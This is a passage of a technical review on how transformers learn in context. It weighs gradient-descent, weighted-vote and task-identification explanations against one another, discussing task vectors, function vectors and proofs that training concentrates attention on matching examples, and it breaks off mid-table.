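But the sum inside the outer softmax is exactly the kernel vote of the aggregation account. To obtain it from a gradient step, Dragutinović and colleagues have to let the learning rate vary with the prompt, so that it shrinks when many examples lie near the query. This varying rate plays the role of the softmax denominator. It also depends on the query, which is odd for a learning rate, since one normally fits a rule before knowing the query. They note the resemblance to non-parametric methods, which include kernel regression. For a single softmax layer on this task, then, "gradient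 descent" and "weighted vote" describe the same computation, and no measurement of the layer could favour one description over the other.

The experiments still help explain why the softmax improves performance. Linear attention did worse on difficult versions of the task because dot products fall off slowly with distance, so many moderately close examples of another class could outweigh an example identical to the query. A gradient step with a well-chosen kernel width and a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, though less well calibrated, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the narrower kernel. In some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the examples farthest from the query and rule out their labels, so even in a model this small, high attention on an example can count against its label.

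Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, describe a softmax model that really does differ from a vote. Their labels are +1 or −1, and the model's task is to output a weight vector θ that separates the two classes. The loss on the examples is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ θ · xᵢ)

so an example contributes little if θ puts it well on the correct side, and a great deal if θ puts it on the wrong side. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

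−∇L(θ) / L(θ) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−yᵢ θ · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−yⱼ θ · xⱼ)

The weights aᵢ are a softmax, so one attention head can compute this step without approximation. Zhang and Cao proved that a model with L layers can perform exactly L such steps.

In this model, attention goes to the examples that the current rule fits worst. If yᵢ θ · xᵢ is 2 for one example and −1 for another, the second, which is misclassified, gets 0.95 of the attention and the first gets 0.05. The prompt contains no query to label, so attention does not depend on similarity to one, and the head copies each input multiplied by its label. The model learns from its examples very effectively, but a search for heavy attention on matching examples would not reveal this.

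Zhang and Cao also proved that training can find these weights, under narrower conditions. They assumed a single layer, Gaussian inputs and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension. They trained the layer to imitate an ordinary gradient step, and it converged to the normalised step instead. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a deeper model whose error shrinks with more layers and more examples. The proof doesn't cover training several layers together, or training on text.

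### The dispute over pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such experiments train a model directly on the ability they are meant to explain. A transformer trained only on regression problems is likely to learn a regression algorithm. A language model is trained to predict ordinary text, little of which consists of lists of inputs and labels. Evidence that a transformer can perform gradient descent, or does so after special training, therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-3 or LLaMA does.

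Dai and colleagues (2023) made a bolder claim about language models. They argued that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves, so that examples in the prompt change the model's activations much as training on those examples would. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the measurements. One similarity score was normalised in a way that could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. With a corrected score, untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as high as trained ones. On one dataset of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.17 and the untrained one 0.18.

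A second measure, based on attention scores, gave the claim more support. The trained model scored clearly higher on three of five datasets, though the similarities were still low. Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning updates an early layer using gradients from all the later layers, whereas in a forward pass an early layer has no access to what later layers compute. A modified form of gradient descent with this same limit resembled in-context learning more closely, and the average corrected score rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

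These results count against the idea that a language model imitates training on its own weights. They barely count against the idea of a small inner predictor, as Deutch and colleagues recognise. The two proposals are both called "gradient descent" but concern different sets of weights.

Shen and colleagues tried to test both versions on LLaMA-7B, using four text classification datasets. They compared giving the model up to eight examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples, adjusting either the whole model or one layer's value matrix. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the methods also differed in which tokens the model assigned high probability. On news topics, the fine-tuned model reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

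I think this is strong evidence against the self-fine-tuning claim and weak evidence against an inner predictor. Fine-tuning billions of weights on eight examples overfits badly, but a small linear predictor built on good features does not necessarily overfit. Nobody knows which weights would correspond to such a predictor, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possibility.

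Their argument from order has a similar limit. Gradient descent on the whole set of examples ignores their order, whereas language models are sensitive to it. But online gradient descent also depends on order, and Shen and colleagues found only that the model was much more sensitive to it than the two step-by-step training methods they tried. Sensitivity to order is a problem for the aggregation account too, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues also note that the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are almost all zeros, unlike LLaMA's. But the construction fixes only certain products of weight matrices, so many less sparse matrices would give the same result. Shen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

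*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) is a later reply that tries to avoid the question of special training. It proves that a prompt's effect on a transformer layer is the same as a change to the weights of the layer's MLP. Suppose that attention outputs a vector a without the examples and a + δ with them, and that the MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Then adding the matrix (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖² to W has exactly the same effect as adding the examples. As the prompt grows token by token, one can write the successive weight changes as gradient steps.

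The identity is correct, but it explains very little about how language models learn, because it also holds for untrained models and for prompts that contain no examples. Dherin and colleagues concede that any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient steps with a suitable choice of loss. The required change to W also differs from query to query, so it isn't a single rule fitted to the examples. Their evidence that the changes resemble real fine-tuning comes from transformers trained on linear regression, so Shen and colleagues' objection still applies.

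Comparisons of behaviour in newer models have given mixed results. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini and two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with nearest-neighbour classification and logistic regression, using the same examples. The nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among similar examples, while logistic regression fits a linear rule by gradient descent. On average, the language models' answers matched those of the nearest-neighbour method slightly more often. Agreement was high only when the examples were relevant to the query. On film reviews, with 20 examples, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time and both classifiers 73%, presumably because it could already recognise a favourable review.

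The data don't support Narnoli and Surdeanu's reading of the result as evidence that attention works more like a vote than like gradient descent. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on most of the datasets, so the test had little power to separate them. On a dataset of offensive posts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear predictor trained by gradient descent might have matched the models better.

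They also describe contrary evidence from Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that rare examples influence language models more than expected ones. We would expect this from a method that learns from its errors, but not from a vote based on similarity alone. Outputs can't show whether a model computes such errors internally, which requires tracing the computation. Gao and Gao did this for sentence labelling and found no gradient-like step.

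## The view that examples tell the model which task to do

In the aggregation and gradient-descent accounts, the model builds its answer from the labels in the prompt. According to the task-identification account, the examples only indicate which skill to use. The model has already learned skills such as translating words and naming capital cities, because predicting ordinary text requires them.

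Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with a prompt that contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities don't reveal Curie's, so GPT-3 must have learned hers in training. The first two lines only make clear that a nationality should come next, rather than, say, a profession.

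### A prediction averaged over possible tasks

Xie and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference. They assume that every document in the training text has a hidden concept that governs how the text unfolds. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Its prediction is then

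p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In a prompt made of examples, the concept is the task. The formula averages the predictions under each possible task, weighting each prediction by the task's probability given the prompt. The vote in the aggregation account is also a weighted average, but over examples instead of tasks.

Suppose that "hot -> cold" could come from a list of opposites or a list of loosely related words, and that the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for the list of opposites. A word is paired with its opposite with probability 0.8 in the list of opposites and 0.2 in the list of related words, so each example that pairs opposites multiplies the odds of the list of opposites by 4. Its probability rises to 0.31 after one such example, 0.64 after two and 0.97 after four. Over the same four examples, the probability of answering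 "early" with "late" rises from 0.26 to 0.78, even if none of them contains "late".

Real prompts are awkward for this theory because they look unlike the training text. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so every jump from one example to the next is improbable and may mislead the model about the task. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if every wrong task θ differs enough from the true task θ*:

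Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ measures how differently the two tasks predict the j-th token of an example, and the right-hand side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the jumps. Longer examples add terms to the sum, which makes the condition easier to meet. The sum includes input tokens as well as labels, which may partly explain why some models tolerate random labels.

The proof assumes that hidden Markov models generate the text, an assumption Han and colleagues later made too. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on about 10 million tokens from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions between tokens. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training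 text, as expected if examples can only select a task the model has already learned.

In the same experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, so sensitivity to order appears even in models trained only to continue text with a hidden concept. LSTMs, an older type of network without this kind of attention, did better than the transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the largest transformer 85%, so inferring a task from examples evidently does not require a transformer's attention heads.

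The theory also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that this is hard to verify, and they derive error bounds that allow for imperfect training. They also criticise a later Bayesian result for implying that examples always make the task less ambiguous. In practice examples sometimes don't help, and they attribute this to some tasks being much more common than others in the training text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

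Even if the formula fits a model's predictions well, it doesn't show how the model computes them. Han and colleagues proved that a kernel average over labels can approach the same predictions, so distinguishing the accounts requires looking inside the network.

### Task vectors

If a model first identifies the task and then applies it, its activations at some layer should contain the task in a form that no longer depends on the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for such a layer. One of their prompts pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", then gives "Corn" as the query, for which the answer is "Yellow".

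They first replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", so that the result could not depend on the real query. They ran the model on this prompt and copied the residual stream at the final arrow after an intermediate layer; this copy is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn" and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector after the same layer. The remaining layers had to produce the answer from the vector and the query.

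Across 18 simple tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Results for LLaMA-13B show how much the tasks differ:

| Task | Query alone | Query and task vector | Query and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| English to Spanish | 5% | 78% | 82% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

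A vector that can trigger a task may still play little part in ordinary prompting. Hendel and colleagues therefore also inserted task vectors into prompts whose examples showed a different task. In one test, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, and the vector came from a prompt whose examples turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so this is good evidence that they mostly rely on the information already at the arrow.

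### Function vectors

A task vector is a whole residual stream, so it doesn't show how the task information got there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced it to particular attention heads. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many correctly labeled prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They selected the heads that did most to restore the right answer, which in GPT-J were 10 of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task.

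Todd and colleagues tested the function vector by giving the model a query without examples and adding the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its ten-example performance the vector recovers.

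How well a function vector works depends heavily on the task. In GPT-J, the function vector produced the right answer for 83% of capital cities, 48% of antonyms and 20% of past tenses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports high scores for antonyms (0.96) and English to Spanish (0.92) in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, with similar results in a Mistral model. But the Mistral model scored only 0.06 on capitalising words, even though the task is easy.

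Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After a text such as 'The word "x" means', where x is a real word, GPT-J produced that word's antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. With the English–French vector, it gave "tous les jours" for "daily".

A function vector is an average over prompts with different queries, so it cannot contain a vote weighted for the current query. But the heads that supply it attend mostly to the label tokens of the examples, as the aggregation account predicts. The attention pattern alone doesn't show whether a head is collecting votes for an answer or information about the task.

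Models seem to reach a task by partly different routes depending on whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the 20 most important heads for function vectors from examples with the 20 for function vectors from instructions. Only 7 heads were in both groups in two Llama models of 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in two larger ones. This is a problem for the simplest version of the task-identification account, in which examples merely point to a stored task, because an instruction that names the task should then have much the same effect inside the model.

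### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

The best argument against treating in-context learning as a vote over the example labels is that the right answer may not be one of them. If a prompt has the examples "hot -> cold" and "big -> small" and the query "early", the answer is "late". In kernel regression, the label vectors for "cold" and "small" both have a 0 in the position for "late", so their weighted sum has a 0 there too, however well the weights match the query to the examples.

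In translation, too, the correct answer for a new word usually appears in none of the examples. LLaMA-13B got about 80% of answers right on antonym and translation tasks in Hendel and colleagues' tests. Han and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem of missing labels by letting the number of examples grow without limit, so that every possible label eventually appears, but ten examples of antonyms contain almost none of the possible labels.

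Real heads copy learned value vectors rather than labels in this form, so the vote could still work if later layers turn a mixture of "cold" and "small" into a general push towards adjectives, from which the query then picks out "late". Todd and colleagues tested a similar idea. They decoded the function vector into probabilities over the vocabulary and built a new vector that favoured the same top 100 words to the same degree. On antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% with the original vector to 5% with the new one. A vector that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens reached 40%, so the full distribution retains some of the information, but a shortlist of suitable answers is far from enough.

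The reply can be defended if the value vectors carry information about how each input relates to its label, but then the head is no longer computing a weighted average of labels.

This argument is decisive for open-ended tasks but doesn't apply to classification, where the right label is normally in the prompt. Invented labels, such as the "bar" that Gao and Gao used for complaints, are hard for the task-identification account to explain, because training can't have taught the model what they stand for. The Bayesian formula would still apply if "complaints are bar" were counted as one of countless possible tasks, but the model would not have learned that task beforehand, and the account depends on prior learning.

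### What attention adds up in an addition task

Addition tasks allow a closer look at what the heads collect. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models five examples of adding a fixed number k, such as "12 → 15" and "40 → 43", followed by a query such as 71. The query gives no hint of k, so the model must infer it from the examples. A weighted average of the labels 15 and 43 lies between them, so it cannot equal the correct answer, 74.

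Hu and colleagues studied function-vector heads because ablations by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) had found them more important than induction heads for this kind of learning. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, three of the 1,024 heads carried most of the information about k. A function vector that took its information about k from these three alone gave 79% accuracy on prompts with no examples, compared with 87% for ordinary five-example prompts. Ablating the three heads in ordinary prompts cut accuracy to 43%. Ablating three others from the 33 heads the researchers had first singled out made almost no difference.

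A head's output is a sum over positions, so Hu and colleagues could split it into the part that each token contributed. The largest contributions came from the label tokens. The vector that a head copied from the token "15" in "12 → 15" corresponded to "add 3", and not to the number 15. This was true even when the examples in a prompt followed different rules, in which case each label token supplied the difference for its own example. To a first approximation, the head computes

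output ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ u(yᵢ − xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the attention weight on the i-th label token and u(k) is the head's vector for "add k".

Here the model aggregates each example's evidence about the rule. It computes a weighted sum over label tokens, as the aggregation account describes, but the result identifies a task, which later layers apply to the query. The two accounts are therefore compatible for this task, since one describes how the model combines information from the examples and the other describes what that information is.

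Bayesian inference gives a reason to expect a sum. If the examples are independent given the task, then

log p(task | prompt) = log p(task) + Σᵢ log p(exampleᵢ | task) + constant

so each example adds its own term of evidence. Attention weights sum to 1, however, so a head delivers something closer to the average evidence than to the total. It can pass on a stronger signal as examples accumulate only if they draw weight away from other positions, such as the attention sink.

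Other work on task and function vectors also supports this view. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that a function vector is approximately a sum of small signals, one from each example, and that clear examples get more weight than ambiguous ones. In this account, an example's weight depends on how much it reveals about the task, while in the aggregation account it depends on how well the example matches the query. If the task is to add 3 and the query is 71, "12 → 15" is as informative about the task as "70 → 73", even though 70 is closer to 71.

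Hu and colleagues also found a departure from simple averaging. When the signal from one example erred in one direction, the others tended to err in the opposite direction. In the most important head, the ten pairwise correlations between the five signals added up to about −1.7 on average. The lowest possible total is −2.5, at which equally variable errors would cancel completely. Later label tokens can draw on earlier examples, so they may be correcting earlier errors. That would resemble learning from errors, as in the gradient-descent account, but correlations can't show that the model computes an error.

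The results were much less clear-cut in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the best three heads gave only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for ordinary prompts. Only one of the three showed clear self-correction. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama has one token for each number below 100, so Llama's clearer results may come partly from how it represents numbers.

### The form of a task and its particular pairs

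For some prompts, the model must get both the general task and a specific fact from the examples. If the examples pair people with sports and the query is about Tim, any example can show that the answer should be a sport, but only the one about Tim can show that his sport is basketball. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the first kind of information the task schema and the second binding, and tries to separate them by activation patching in nine models of up to 13 billion parameters.

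For the schema, Kim copied the output of a late MLP at the query from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports. This raised the probability of food words in every trial. For binding, Kim used two prompts that gave Tim different sports and copied the whole residual stream at the query, near the end of the network, from the first prompt into the second. The model then named the sport from the first prompt in 62% of trials.

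These figures don't prove that there are two separable mechanisms, although Kim presents them as a double dissociation. The schema test counts any shift of probability towards food, while the binding test requires one exact word to become the most likely answer, so we should expect lower scores on the binding test. The patches also differ in kind. A residual stream taken so late contains nearly everything the model is about to output, including the fact that the answer is a sport. Showing a double dissociation would require some patches that change the schema but not the pairs and others that change the pairs but not the schema, with both outcomes measured each time.

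The analysis of errors is weaker still. It covers 11 failures in one model, eight of which gave the label of another example. Kim attributes these eight to a bias towards recent examples, although the definition of this error type includes labels from any wrong example, wherever it stood in the prompt. Kim also concludes that strong prior knowledge makes binding harder, but in one of the paper's tables binding succeeded 83% of the time for outputs the model already favoured and 42% of the time for those it did not.

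The distinction is still useful because attention has to gather the two kinds of information differently. A head can extract the pattern that names go with sports by averaging over all the examples, whatever the query is. To find Tim's sport, it has to match the query to the one example that mentions Tim.

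## Whether training makes attention concentrate on matching examples

A head can find the one example that mentions Tim only if its query and key matrices give matching pairs a high score. Such matrices exist, but training might produce different ones. For several small models, researchers have proved that training moves nearly all the attention onto matching examples. These proofs cover only particular kinds of tasks. In experiments with two-layer models, the same attention pattern can appear suddenly, late in training, and can later disappear.

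### A new lookup table in every prompt

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) analyses how softmax attention changes during training on a simple regression task. The inputs come from a fixed set of K orthonormal vectors, v₁ to v_K, called features. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is 0. A prompt contains N examples whose inputs are randomly chosen features, followed by a query from the same set. The label of an input x is w · x, where w is a random vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The components of w are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

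The rule is linear, but each prompt amounts to a lookup table because the labels w · v₁, w · v₂ and so on are uncorrelated random numbers. With K = 4, one prompt might pair the four features with 0.7, −1.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the next might pair them with four other numbers. If the query is v₂, any example with v₂ has exactly the label needed, and the labels of the other features don't help predict it.

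The model is a single softmax attention head. Each example's input and label share one token, and the head computes its scores from the inputs and averages the labels:

ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ = Σₖ Attnₖ (w · vₖ)

Attnₖ is the total attention weight on examples whose input is vₖ, so when the query is vₖ, it is the matching mass. In the aggregation account, attention weights determine how much each example's label counts in a vote, and Huang and colleagues built that vote into their model. Their theorem can therefore show that training makes the vote favour matching examples, but not that an unrestricted transformer would learn to combine labels this way.

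### Why the loss favours full concentration

For a query vₖ, the right answer is w · vₖ, and the error is

ŷ − w · vₖ = −(1 − Attnₖ)(w · vₖ) + Σₘ≠ₖ Attnₘ (w · vₘ)

Training minimises half the expected square of this error. The labels are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the cross terms average to zero and leave

loss = ½ [ (1 − Attnₖ)² + Σₘ≠ₖ Attnₘ² ]

Attention on a non-matching example therefore raises the loss in two ways, by taking weight away from the right label and by adding an unrelated number. With four equally common features and uniform attention, the loss is ½ (0.5625 + 0.1875) = 0.375. If the matching mass rises to 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly, the loss falls to about 0.007. The loss reaches zero only when the matching mass is 1.

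When labels are numbers, a prediction that gives the right number only a small weight and mixes in unrelated numbers is poor. Classification requires less concentration, because the right label only has to outweigh each of the others. Training in this proof therefore favours full concentration partly because the labels are numerical and the loss is squared error.

The loss also determines how fast attention moves. Its gradient pushes up the score for a matching pair in proportion to

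Attnₖ × [ (1 − Attnₖ)² + Σₘ≠ₖ Attnₘ² ]

This push is never negative, so the matching score rises throughout training. If the other features share the remaining weight equally, the push is proportional to a(1 − a)², where a is the matching mass, and it peaks at a = 1/3. With 100 features, a(1 − a)² is about 0.01 under uniform attention, 0.15 when the matching mass is a third, and 0.01 again when it is 0.9, so attention concentrates slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

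### The theorem for common and rare features

Huang and colleagues start training with all scores at zero, so attention is uniform. They assume that the features are about equally common and that the prompts are long compared with the number of features. For any small ε, gradient descent with learning rate η then brings the loss within ε of its minimum in a number of steps of order at most

K² log K / η + K log(K / √ε) / (εη)

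After that, (1 − Attnₖ)² is at most a constant times ε for almost every prompt. The minimum loss is slightly above zero because a random prompt occasionally contains no matching example.

The two terms correspond to two phases of training. In the first, the score for matching examples rises to about log K, while the other scores hardly change. With K = 100 equally common features, the natural log of K is 4.6, and a score advantage of that size gives matching examples half of the attention. In the second phase, their share of the attention approaches 1, reaching 0.9 at a score advantage of 6.8.

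The trained layer also works for a vector w unlike any used in training, as long as the features are the same. It has learned a procedure for looking up labels, since the layer could not succeed by recognising one of a few stored tasks when w is new in every prompt.

The order of learning changes if one feature is much more common than the rest. Training is quick when the query is the common feature, because uniform attention already gives matching examples a large share. If the query is a rare feature, the model first learns to ignore the common one. Suppose half the examples contain the common feature and the other half are divided equally among 100 rare ones. For a rare query, uniform attention puts 0.5 on the common feature and only 0.005 on matching examples, for a loss of 0.62. Removing all attention from the common feature lowers the loss to about 0.50. Doubling the attention on matching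 examples lowers it by less than 0.01.

For a rare query, Huang and colleagues prove that training goes through four phases:

1. The score for the common feature falls to about −0.5 log K, while the matching score stays near zero.
2. That fall almost stops, and the matching score climbs to about 0.5 log K.
3. The matching score rises rapidly to log K.
4. The matching mass approaches 1.

Rare features take much longer to learn than the common one, but the model eventually predicts their labels just as accurately.

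### Inputs that match only in part

Two complaints about different subjects share the property that decides the label and differ in nearly everything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, included a simple version of this difficulty. Each of their inputs has the form

x = μⱼ + κνₖ

where μⱼ is one of M₁ relevant patterns, νₖ is one of M₂ irrelevant patterns, and κ is a random number between −½ and ½ at most. All the patterns are orthogonal and have the same length. Each task picks two relevant patterns and gives inputs with one of them the label +1 and inputs with the other −1. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels.

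The model has one softmax attention head and an MLP with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the query, key and value matrices and most of the MLP. The training tasks must pair every relevant pattern with +1 as often as with −1, so no pattern has a fixed label that the model could memorise. As few as M₁ of the M₁(M₁ − 1) possible tasks can satisfy this condition.

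The theorem describes what the query and key matrices learn to do. They enlarge the relevant part of each input until its size is at least of order √(log M₁), while the parts along all other patterns stay much smaller. When the query and an example share a relevant pattern, the dot product of the query vector and the key multiplies two such sizes and is of order log M₁. The exponential in the softmax turns this into a power of M₁, which gives the bound

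matching mass ≥ 1 − Θ(1/M₁^C)

for a constant C greater than 1. Here Θ means "of the order of". If M₁ is 100 and the score advantage is 2 ln 100, or about 9.2, a matching example receives 10,000 times as much weight as any other. Even if only one example in ten matches, the matching mass is then 0.999. With only a few patterns the bound promises much less, because it leaves the constant in front of 1/M₁^C unspecified.

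The MLP's prediction then depends on the label that the head has copied, not on the pattern that led the head to it. The head's output has an input part, close to the query's relevant pattern, and a label part, close to the vector for +1 or its opposite for −1. In the input part, the MLP neurons with large weights respond to the average of all relevant patterns, so they respond equally to each pattern. In the label part, each of these neurons responds to one of the two labels. In the one-layer model, about 15% of the neurons kept small weights. Removing those did no harm, while removing neurons with large weights raised the error.

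Training requires longer prompts and more steps when fewer training examples contain either of the task's two deciding patterns. If α is the fraction that do, the required length of a training prompt grows in proportion to 1/α, and the number of training steps in proportion to α^(−2/3). Halving α doubles the required length and multiplies the number of steps by about 1.6. A test prompt also needs to be longer if fewer of its examples match the query.

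The trained model can even handle some relevant patterns that it has never seen. A new pattern must be a combination of the old ones,

μ′ = Σᵢ kᵢ μᵢ, with Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ 1

and must have the same length as they do. Thus (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 qualifies, because its coefficients sum to 1.41, but (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2 does not, because its coefficients sum to zero. New relevant patterns must also be orthogonal to each other, and new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old irrelevant ones. The condition on the sum probably comes from the MLP. Its neurons respond to the average relevant pattern, and the dot product of μ′ with that average is proportional to the sum of the coefficients.

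Li and colleagues tested these predictions with six relevant and 24 irrelevant patterns, using training prompts of 20 examples. They trained the one-layer model on six of the 30 possible tasks and a small version of GPT-2 (three layers, two heads per layer) on 24 of them. On new patterns, the GPT-2 model made errors on fewer than 1% of queries when the coefficients summed to at least 1, and on more when the sum was smaller. It also needed longer prompts when fewer examples matched.

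Attention in the one-layer model became concentrated on matching examples, including those with new patterns, but the researchers tested the mechanism only in that model. The GPT-2 results support the theorem's predictions about errors, but they don't show that a deeper model reaches its answers the same way.

Li and colleagues also compared the one-layer transformer with nearest-neighbour methods and with linear and kernel classifiers, giving each the same examples. When 80% of the examples contained deciding patterns, the transformer had little advantage. At 60%, it needed the fewest examples to reach a low error. It had learned from earlier prompts in training which parts of an input to ignore, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour method compares whole inputs.

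### How much depends on the assumptions

Orthogonal features make matching easy, but they also make the aggregation and gradient-descent accounts hard to distinguish. A first gradient step weights each label by the dot product of its input with the query. With orthonormal inputs, this is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the step also uses only matching examples. If all K features are equally common, a learning rate of K gives the right answer. The concentration of attention that Huang and colleagues prove is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

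*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) replaces orthogonality with the weaker requirement that the features stay a certain distance apart. The labels may follow a nonlinear function, as long as its slope is bounded by L and each feature's label clearly differs from that of at least one other feature. Attention on matching examples still approaches 1, and a larger L generally speeds this up because it makes the labels easier to tell apart. In a simulation with four features and 100 examples per prompt, the loss approached zero after about 250 passes through the training data for L = 0.1 and about 200 for L = 1.

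But in that proof, each input is practically identical to one of K features, and the prompts are long enough to contain many copies of each feature. With continuous inputs, there may be no exact match for attention to concentrate on.

The proof by Huang and colleagues also simplifies the problem by fixing the value matrix so that the head passes on labels unchanged. Training then only has to learn where to attend. They show that this restriction hardly affects the lowest loss the model can reach, but it could still affect whether and how fast training reaches it. Li, Wang and colleagues trained the value matrix too, and attention still concentrated.

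But the model already gave more weight to similar inputs before training. Its query and key matrices began as small multiples of the identity on the inputs, so the initial scores were proportional to the dot product between each input and the query. With the largest allowed starting value, 0.2, and the pattern length of 3 used in the experiments, an example that shares the query's relevant pattern starts with about 43% more weight than one that doesn't. The theorem thus shows that training strengthens an existing bias toward similar inputs.

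The most important difference from a language model is that these proofs represent each example as a single token, so one layer is enough. With ordinary prompts, the model must also learn an earlier step that copies each input to its label token.

### Learning to pair labels with inputs

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that training can produce both steps in a simplified two-layer transformer. In their sequences, each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. If the sequence is a list of examples, each label's parent is the input just before it. The positions of tokens and their parents are the same in every sequence, but the probability of each token given its parent changes between sequences, so the model has to estimate it from the prompt.

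After training, the first layer attends from each token to its parent, with a weight that approaches 1 in long sequences. In the second layer, the query attends to the tokens whose parents match it and averages them. When the sequence is a list of examples, this means averaging the labels of the examples whose inputs match the query.

In the proof, the gradient on the attention between two positions depends on their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. A label depends directly on its own input and is related to other tokens only through that input, if at all. The gradient is therefore largest for the label's own input, so gradient descent increases attention to it fastest.

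This result removes the assumption of shared tokens but adds others. Nichani and colleagues hold most of the weights fixed and train the two layers one after the other. They also require every token to have some chance of following every other, which rules out examples whose labels are always correct. In their experiments with ten possible tokens and sequences of length 20, a two-layer model developed the same structure even when all its weights were free to change.

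The proof helps explain why such circuits can take a long time to form. The gradient for the first layer is proportional to the second layer's preference for matching tokens, which starts out slight. If that preference were zero, the first layer would receive no signal to pair labels with inputs, because nothing would yet use the pairs.

### A slow start and a sudden jump

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained both layers of a two-layer attention network together and saw a long delay in learning. Each layer had one attention head, and an MLP after the second layer chose among 32 labels. Each prompt contained eight examples, with separate tokens for inputs and labels. The inputs were noisy points from many classes, and at least one example belonged to the same class as the query.

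Reddy tested in-context learning on classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy rose slowly for a long time, then suddenly became almost perfect. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The query's attention moved to the label tokens during this phase, but it didn't favour the correct label. The first layer began to attend to the previous token, and the query to the matching label, only when accuracy jumped.

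Reddy reproduced the jump with a simplified model of an induction head. In a slightly different notation, the attention on the right label in a prompt of N examples is

exp(y) / (exp(y) + 2N), with y = m exp(b) / (exp(b) + N)

Here b measures how strongly the first layer favours the previous token, and m how strongly the second layer favours a match. For eight examples, the formula gives:

| Previous-token strength b | Matching strength m | Attention on the right label |
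|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
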